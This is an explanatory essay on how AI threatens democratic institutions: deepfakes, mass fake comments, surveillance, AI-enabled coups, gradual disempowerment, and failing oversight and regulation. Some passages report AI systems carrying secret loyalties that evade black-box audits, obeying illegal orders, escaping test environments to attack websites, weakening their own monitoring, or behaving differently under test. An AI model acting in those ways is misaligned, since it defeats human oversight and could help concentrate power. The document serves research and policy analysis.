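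Some of the ads were crude attacks. In one described by PolitiFact, a lifelike version of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to call Jesus a "radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. But an ad can use AI without deceiving anyone, and 48% of the ads in the May count included a disclaimer. A count of ads also can't show whether they changed any votes.

Campaigns mostly use AI in more mundane ways. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, which may be good for democracy if cheap writing help lets outsiders compete.

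The same study comes closer than most to testing whether institutions make a difference, because it compares candidates in the 26 states that had passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections with candidates elsewhere. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI content overall, though they used modestly less in federal races. The laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, and a candidate who uses a chatbot to write a biography isn't breaking them, so this result doesn't show that they failed. But courts have not yet tested the laws much, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that state election boards often lack the technical ability to check what campaigns publish.

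Voters can't rely on chatbots to detect fakes either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected claims about rigged voting machines and other election conspiracies, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created it themselves.

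Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry voters will start to doubt genuine evidence. A politician could then dismiss a real scandal as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. It won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but it mostly failed against video. They ran their experiments before convincing fake video was easy to make, so the tactic may now work against video too. It should work best where there is no court or newspaper that both sides trust, but the experiments did not test this.

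### What does cheap text cost the people who have to read it?

Officials, judges and editors can't ignore text as easily as voters can, because reading it is their job. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

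None of this required a language model, and investigators could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same phrases. Language models can avoid that repetition. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them.

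American agencies aren't supposed to treat public comments as votes, which limits the damage from mass-produced comments. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describe another problem that would remain even if every comment came from a real person. Officials have often taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it is weak evidence of either.

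Legislators face the same difficulty. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Legislators replied to the AI's emails almost as often as to the students', and the reply rates differed by less than two percentage points.

In courts, the extra work comes partly from citations to cases that don't exist. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions around the world that dealt with material invented by AI. A lawyer can generate a false citation in a second, but the judge or the opposing side has to search for the case to be sure it isn't real. This should hurt most in overloaded courts, such as India's, which have about 50 million pending cases. Charlotin's list can't show whether it does, because courts that are too busy to check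 citations will miss the false ones, and their decisions won't be listed.

Newspapers with few editors may be vulnerable for a similar reason. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories under their names. Ahmed reports that the operatives targeted small and medium-sized outlets, and that some legitimate outlets published the work. The operatives may have thought that small outlets check less carefully or are more willing to accept unknown freelancers.

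Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI will intensify existing inequalities, because consultations and other official channels already favour organised groups with money. They argue for this effect but don't measure it, and AI writing tools could also help people who find official forms difficult. A recent immigrant who could never have written a formal objection to a planning decision can now write one in an evening. But if the council responds to the surge in comments by accepting them only from registered organisations, that immigrant will again be unable to object.

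### Does facial recognition stop protests?

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 European AI experts in mid-2024 about risks to democracy. Of these, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation, a difference of two people. The survey is too small and too old to rank the dangers, but it suggests that deepfakes are only one of them. AI can also help governments watch their citizens.

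The best-known evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition technology, apparently in response.

Finding out whether the cameras worked was harder, because places that buy more cameras may differ in many other ways. The researchers used the weather to get around this, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day than in heavy rain, and the weather doesn't affect a police department's budget. They found that weather suited to protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had not. Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years.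 So repression can help an AI industry grow, and the industry can then supply better tools for repression.

Some of the measured fall in unrest could reflect less reporting, because the data come from news reports and an official who buys cameras may also suppress the news. Cameras also arrive along with more police, and the study can't fully separate their effects. People can still protest despite the cameras. In November 2022, crowds demonstrated against Covid restrictions in several closely watched Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

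China was already an autocracy, so the study cannot show what facial recognition does to a struggling democracy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) comes closer. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find the same pattern for AI from the United States. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of the importing countries' institutions.

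Of the mechanisms here, surveillance has the best evidence that AI and weak politics go together, but that evidence only shows a correlation. A government that is becoming more repressive will buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, and it might have weakened the courts just as much without the cameras. Someone still has to make the arrests, so how far these tools let a ruler manage without loyal police and soldiers is a separate question.

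### Does AI wear institutions down, or were they failing already?

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think AI harms even institutions that nobody is attacking. In their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law, universities, a free press and civic life. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), a summary of a conversation about the essay, says that in most cases the systems are working as intended.

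Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. AI erodes expertise, for example when junior lawyers let a chatbot do the research that would have taught them the law. It cuts deliberation short, because officials accept an answer they would once have had to argue over and justify to each other. It also isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit claim never meets the official who might have noticed that the rule was unfair, and the official never hears about the problem. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions earn their legitimacy through these slow human dealings, so an agency could become faster and lose the public's trust at the same time.

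Some evidence from medicine supports the point about expertise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It is much harder to measure whether a ministry's staff have become worse at judging policy than to count the growths a clinic misses.

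Many institutions were failing long before anyone could blame AI. Freedom House had been reporting yearly declines in global freedom for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. American local newspapers were also closing in large numbers well before then, because advertisers had moved online. One could therefore object that AI is a convenient excuse for damage done by bad management, low budgets and politicians who wanted weaker institutions.

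Australia's Robodebt scheme offers evidence for both sides. From 2015 the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from their annual tax records. If the figures didn't match, it demanded money back. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The software did only simple arithmetic, so this was not AI, but it removed the human checks that Hartzog and Silbey value. The scheme also lasted for years because officials continued it despite legal advice that the method was unlawful. The courts still provided a check, and a legal challenge helped to make the government abandon the method in 2019.

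The objection is weaker than it looks as a defence of AI. If institutions were already failing, they were less able to catch the errors that automation introduces, so political dysfunction would make the harm from AI worse. The objection does count against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI and civic institutions are incompatible. If they are right, a well-run agency that adopts AI should lose expertise and public trust much as a badly run one does, whereas it should cope if good management is what matters. Researchers could test this by comparing the thousands of public bodies now adopting the same few AI tools, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

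## Could advanced AI let rulers do without the people who hold them in check?

Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to put them into practice, and workers to pay most of the taxes that fund the government. Any of these people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and the special forces commander later testified that he had ignored an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to overturn it.

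Advanced AI could weaken the check on rulers by doing the work of people who might refuse to do it. Facial recognition already helps governments find protesters, but officers still have to arrest them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) imagines a future in which elites and workers, who have always needed each other, no longer do because of capable AI and humanoid robots. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolution. An elite that neither needed workers nor feared them would have a reason to dismantle public education. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

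Someone could use such AI to seize power deliberately, or people could lose their influence without anyone planning it.

### How could AI help someone seize power?

In an AI-enabled coup, AI does the work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how this might happen. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that robots can replace soldiers, though no army has such robots yet.

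In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers take over by force, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups but are more vulnerable to executive coups. Davidson cites Venezuela as a completed case and Hungary as a more recent move in that direction. Democratic backsliding can therefore be the early stage of a coup, and AI could help a leader finish it.

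The simplest method is to make AI systems openly loyal to one person. Suppose an army replaces some of its soldiers with robots during a standoff with a rival power. The president insists that the robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. Some of the robots then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. This scenario is fairly plausible because military AI today follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether they are legal. A robot that refused illegal orders would have to make legal judgements itself, and many generals would be reluctant to trust it.

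In a healthy democracy, legislators could hold hearings about this gap, and a court could order the army to close it. After years of backsliding, the president's party may control the legislature, the judges may owe the president their jobs, and officers may expect to be fired if they object. In Davidson's scenario, the president succeeds partly because he has "already set a precedent of really nailing people who push back".

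The president wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they think will win a coup. That is why plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks 10% of a robot army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

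The chief executive of an AI company could not openly demand the army's loyalty but might obtain it secretly. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including some that the army later bought. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that testers without access to a model's inner workings detected few of the loyalties that researchers had hidden, though checks on the training data worked well. Backsliding matters less for this method, since a dominant president can demand loyalty openly, as Davidson points out. But backsliding could leave the government without independent inspectors who might catch a disloyal company.

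Plotters could also keep the best AI for themselves. Companies already use new models internally months before releasing them, and training costs are rising so fast that fewer organisations may be able to compete. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could find legal loopholes, plan propaganda and hack military systems before its opponents understood what was happening. Much of this advantage would disappear if the legislature, the courts and the opposition had similar AI. But a president who has already weakened the legislature can more easily cite national security to put all AI development under one agency and deny everyone else access. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He expects a leader to use the AI mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the army and the government.

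Safety research would not necessarily prevent such a coup. Much of it aims to make AI do what its operators want, and a robot that obeys a would-be dictator meets that aim. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second only to an AI takeover in importance, and above terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. He reasons that many powerful people want more power, whereas very few people want to kill everyone. He seems right about motives, but it is much harder to judge how often the desire for power would lead to a successful coup, because the scenarios depend on machines that nobody has built.

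### Would the proposed safeguards work?

The Forethought researchers propose safeguards against each method. The last column of this table lists the people who would probably have to enforce them.

| Method | Proposed safeguards | Who would have to enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Train government and military AI to follow the law; let no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup | Legislators, judges and senior officers |
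| Hidden loyalties | Let outside auditors inspect training data and the insides of models; buy military AI from several companies | AI companies, auditors and procurement officials |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Share strong systems with the legislature and oversight bodies; make companies disclose what their internal models can do | Legislators and regulators |

The Forethought researchers acknowledge that a leader who already controls the people meant to hold leaders in check could remove many of the safeguards. They still expect safeguards to help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came up. They also want AI companies to write limits into their government contracts, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

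A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this idea in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, though it did not object to military work in general. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

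In late February and early March, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. It also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin lists these measures in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

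Lin ruled in August that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the Pentagon's worry that heavily restricted AI might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in November.

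So the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its terms, though it did not rewrite them. It can also buy from a competitor that accepts fewer limits, which is easier if the army follows the advice to use several suppliers. The dispute is not evidence that anyone planned a coup. The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument in its favour, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Still, contract terms can restrain a government only if courts protect the companies that insist on them, and so far two courts have reached opposite results under different laws.

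### Could people lose their influence without a coup?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which nobody seizes power and each AI system does what its operators ask, yet people end up with little say over their own lives. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human workers.

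In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most jobs, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People might still be richer than they are now, through shares or government payments, but have less and less control over the economy. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

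Culture could change in a similar way. A destructive ideology has always needed human followers, so one that ruined the communities it spread through tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any person. This is the most speculative part of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that the change could start if teams that let AI shape their judgements outcompete teams that don't. More and more important work could then drift away from what people value.

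Advanced AI could make a government's revenue depend less on its citizens. Imagine a country that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If the government neglects schools, it will have fewer skilled workers to tax in 20 years. If it provokes a general strike, it will lose money within weeks. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and 80% of the revenue comes from taxes on the profits of four AI companies. Neglecting schools saves money, and a general strike costs the treasury very little. The finance minister mainly has to keep the four chief executives happy. Citizens can still vote, but ignoring them no longer costs the government much revenue. If AI also replaces the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry that officers will side with protesters.

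Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies heavily and paying everyone an income, would make people dependent on the government's goodwill. The state would then have the economic leverage over citizens that they once had over it. Meanwhile, the companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion to win looser rules, which would help them make still more money. A country where industry already writes the rules would start further along in this process.

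Elections could continue despite all this. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar imagined a United States in which parties choose their candidates using biased AI tools from big technology companies, and so end up with candidates who favour those companies. The candidates compete by promising bigger payments, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The usual democracy indices might not capture much of this, since people would still vote and their votes could be counted honestly. Hadshar also worries that people would struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift of power. That would presumably be hardest where corruption is already common.

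*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a large loss of influence becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of getting it back. Governments have nationalised industries and broken up monopolies before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could predict and suppress unrest, which would remove revolt as a last resort. Their case for permanence therefore depends much more on automating police and soldiers than on automating office work.

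### Could many small shocks lead to collapse?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. The decisive route is a sudden disaster caused by a single superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, smaller harms build up until one more shock causes a permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do. Companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for an adequate basic income. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with trusted leaders and money in reserve might have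 got through the same blackout. So gridlock and distrust would add to the danger even if AI did not contribute to them.

Kasirzadeh describes systems that break, while Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that may run very well without serving people. Reducing one danger can increase the other. A power grid that repaired itself, for example, would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely, but it would also replace the engineers who could have gone on strike.

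Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be irreversible. She accepts that nobody yet knows which warning signs would show that a society was close to the threshold, and proposes simulations to find out. For now, her model is a poor basis for a forecast, though it does give researchers a good reason to study these harms together. If she is right, work on surveillance or disinformation may also reduce existential risk, so there is less of a trade-off between addressing present harms and preventing AI catastrophe than there seems to be.

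### What could keep rulers dependent on people?

A ruler could do without people only if AI could replace almost everyone whose refusal matters. Hadshar says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its late-2025 level. Robots have advanced more slowly than software, although the Forethought researchers cite a rough estimate that the hourly cost of a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 to under $1.

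How much automation is needed depends on whether the aim is to take power or keep it. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Keeping power is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unwilling to cooperate. A ruler with robot soldiers but human farmers, engineers and doctors could face the same problem.

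The owners of advanced AI also have rivals. If several companies and governments have similar systems, they can help stop one another from taking over, and the Forethought researchers agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous. But rivalry also drives gradual disempowerment, because it pushes companies and armies to replace people with AI. And powerful people who restrain each other don't necessarily protect anyone else. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 limited his power, but most English peasants gained very little from it.

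Ordinary people may resist long before they lose their leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that every feedback in their scenarios makes the danger worse, whereas real people organise and fight back when they feel threatened. The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by the prospect of resistance, because he thinks the conflict people start in expectation of very advanced AI could be among the worst disruptions and could begin before such AI exists.

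Voters can also act after years of backsliding. In 2023, Polish voters ended the majority of a governing party that had spent eight years weakening the courts. With AI, voters might not act in time. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every job, so voters might feel better off in the years when they most need to act. Hadshar accepts that almost nobody wants a tiny group to run the world, but she thinks people could fail to prevent it because events move too fast, a war or mass unemployment distracts them, or rising wealth makes them less inclined to resist.

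Oil states provide the closest real-world evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on jobs, schools and healthcare for their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, is therefore wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudis still cannot vote their rulers out, however. But Botswana, which depends heavily on diamonds, has held regular elections since 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence that year.

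We can't learn from oil states what happens when a ruler can do without both taxpayers and troops, because even the Saudi king needs human soldiers. But the differences between these countries suggest that it matters whether a country has strong institutions before it finds oil. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. If AI profits affect politics as oil does, they will do the most damage in countries whose institutions are already weak when the money arrives.

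## How does political dysfunction make advanced AI more dangerous?

Bad politics could also let companies build and release AI systems that a better government would stop. In a post of 12 September 2026, Sirota called corruption the "real" existential risk because he thinks it prevents the "simple, straightforward things" that would keep AI in check.

In *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira asked Sirota how likely humanity is to be doomed, and Sirota settled on "way higher than 10%". Sirota also said that Americans may have lost the ability to focus on a problem together. He recalled that in the 1980s the film WarGames frightened President Reagan, and Congress later passed computer security laws.

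His argument about corruption has four steps that can be checked:

1. Simple safeguards would keep AI under control.
2. Politicians are blocking those safeguards.
3. They are doing it because the industry has bought influence.
4. The industry can keep the safeguards blocked even when the public demands them.

### Did corruption kill the kill switch?

Sirota's example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made AI companies liable for harm their models caused and required a "kill switch" for models that went rogue, according to MPR News (2024).

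Both safeguards have practical problems. Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. A company can turn off a model on its own computers, but not a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download. Somebody also has to notice the problem first, which is harder when agents weaken their own monitoring.

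Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so they take more care beforehand. Sirota credits this point to Matt Stoller, a writer on monopolies. But no company can pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct. Liability should therefore work best against medium-sized disasters. It could also help with larger ones, since a company that fixes the cause of a small failure may prevent a bigger one.

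The second step is only partly right, because California's legislators passed the bill overwhelmingly before Governor Newsom vetoed it. It is unclear whether lobbying swayed him. Many AI companies had spent the previous year lobbying against AI regulation alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, according to KQED. But the industry was split on this bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round after legislators adopted its suggestions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Newsom said the bill focused on the largest models when smaller ones could be just as disruptive.

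Nobody has shown that Newsom received anything in return for the veto, which makes it very different from the bribery in Ohio. He also had a reason unrelated to donations to protect AI companies, since California collects a lot of tax from people who work in technology. That incentive is closer to capture than to corruption, and a ban on campaign donations wouldn't remove it.

The fourth step has held up least well. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the law and that legislators gave up the liability provisions. Six days after Sirota's post, Newsom told state agencies to work out how California could require a kill switch after all. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026)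 attributes the change to growing public alarm after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' websites.

Newsom's order did not require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported. It asked for recommendations. Newsom released them on 18 November, and they include a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). California could still end up with a weak law or none.

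So the industry's influence was strongest while few voters were paying attention, and it shrank once they were frightened. Lobbying probably helped to delay one safeguard by two years and dilute another. That supports a weaker claim than Sirota's, but two years is a long time in AI. A government that acts only after a frightening incident will also be too late if the first serious one is impossible to recover from.

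### Can the US government tell whether a model is dangerous?

A legislature that wants to regulate AI may have no one who can examine AI systems. In the United States, examining them is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department office that the administration has renamed twice.

Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Congress's explanatory statement for 2026 gives the centre up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. That money comes out of at least $55 million for AI work at the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose total budget is $1.85 billion.

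The comparison with drug regulation exaggerates the gap, because the FDA reviews thousands of products and inspects factories around the world, and drug companies' fees cover most of the cost. Britain is a fairer comparison: the American centre gets about one-eighth of the funding its British counterpart does, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although most of the leading AI companies are American. The centre also has to compete with those companies for staff. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each, so any one of them could pay for the centre for ten years.

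Besides being short of money, the centre has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of getting it. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI was among those who asked for the centre to get more money and support, which suggests that not all of the industry wants weak oversight.

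Critics also worry about the centre's independence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could then alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that kept its results secret would help the president understand AI but be much less useful to Congress or the public.

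Testing is voluntary. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. For cars, by contrast, federal officials run crash tests, publish the results and set standards that manufacturers must meet. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could tell the company but could not stop the release, and a bigger budget wouldn't change that. Britain's institute, set up in 2023, also began without the power to block a model.

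Light regulation of AI is a policy, even if its critics dislike it. Trump opposes most controls on AI, and voters elected him. But even light regulation requires some knowledge of what the companies are doing, and losing two directors in a year while hiding the results from Congress looks more like dysfunction than policy.

Legislators often can't fill the gap themselves. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger recalls a senator asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money if it was free. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence. Few legislators understand pharmacology either, so they rely on staff and agencies who do. The US Congress used to have its own Office of Technology Assessment to provide this kind of expertise,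 but closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

Rusbridger's better example is the 2008 financial crisis, when almost nobody outside the banks understood the derivatives, and even the banks' own boards often did not. AI is in a similar position now, and the problem may be worse for the risk of losing control of AI. Regulators could at least read the derivative contracts, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

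### What did the AI industry's campaign money buy?

Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the immediate danger is that the people who build AI will decide how governments treat it. One way to do that is through elections. Leading the Future, a political group with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to elect candidates who favour light regulation. By April 2026, the industry's network of super PACs had more than $100 million in the bank, according to Sirota, in *Why Is AI Afraid Of This One Guy?*. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.)

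That figure is the amount the groups had available, not the amount they spent. It is also different from the $137 million that campaigns of all kinds spent on ads made with AI. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but related non-profits can keep most of their donors secret, so official filings leave out part of the money.

The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who was running for Congress. Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, sponsored a New York law on the safety of the most powerful models, which makes it fairly clear that the network wanted to oppose such laws. Money also went to the other side. In February, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

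The AI industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Transformer also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

This result appears to count against Sirota's theory, since politicians whom the industry owned should have done better, but it reveals little about what the same money could buy in a quieter year. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that backed Republicans in close races would have lost many of them whatever it spent. Transformer also did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

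Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and roughly $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost. The following summer, Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted, with many Democratic votes. Some of those Democrats may have agreed with the law, and some may have feared that the industry would spend against them as it had against Brown. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't see the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

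The new Congress will take up the pending bills after January, and its votes will show whether the AI industry's political spending worked. If the bills pass with serious enforcement, the industry will have wasted much of that money.

### Why would rivals cut corners on safety?

Capture matters within a country. Between countries, and between companies that no government restrains, the problem is that each competitor fears what will happen if another builds advanced AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this fear.

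Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

The model represents political hostility as enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

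Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. With *n* teams, every team chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

If two teams hate each other completely (*μ* = 1), the formula gives a safety level of *s* = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Neither team moves from that level because the gain and loss from a small change cancel out. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5, so the team would gain about 0.005. But it was already going to win half the time, and those wins would now be 0.01 less safe, a loss of 0.005.

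If enmity falls to 0.5, a team gets half the value of a win when its rival succeeds safely. Overtaking that rival is then worth less, and both teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster for *μ* = 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

Having more teams increases the danger here, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Greater differences in skill reduce the danger. If *μ* were 2, even two completely hostile teams would choose full safety, since cutting corners would seldom change who won.

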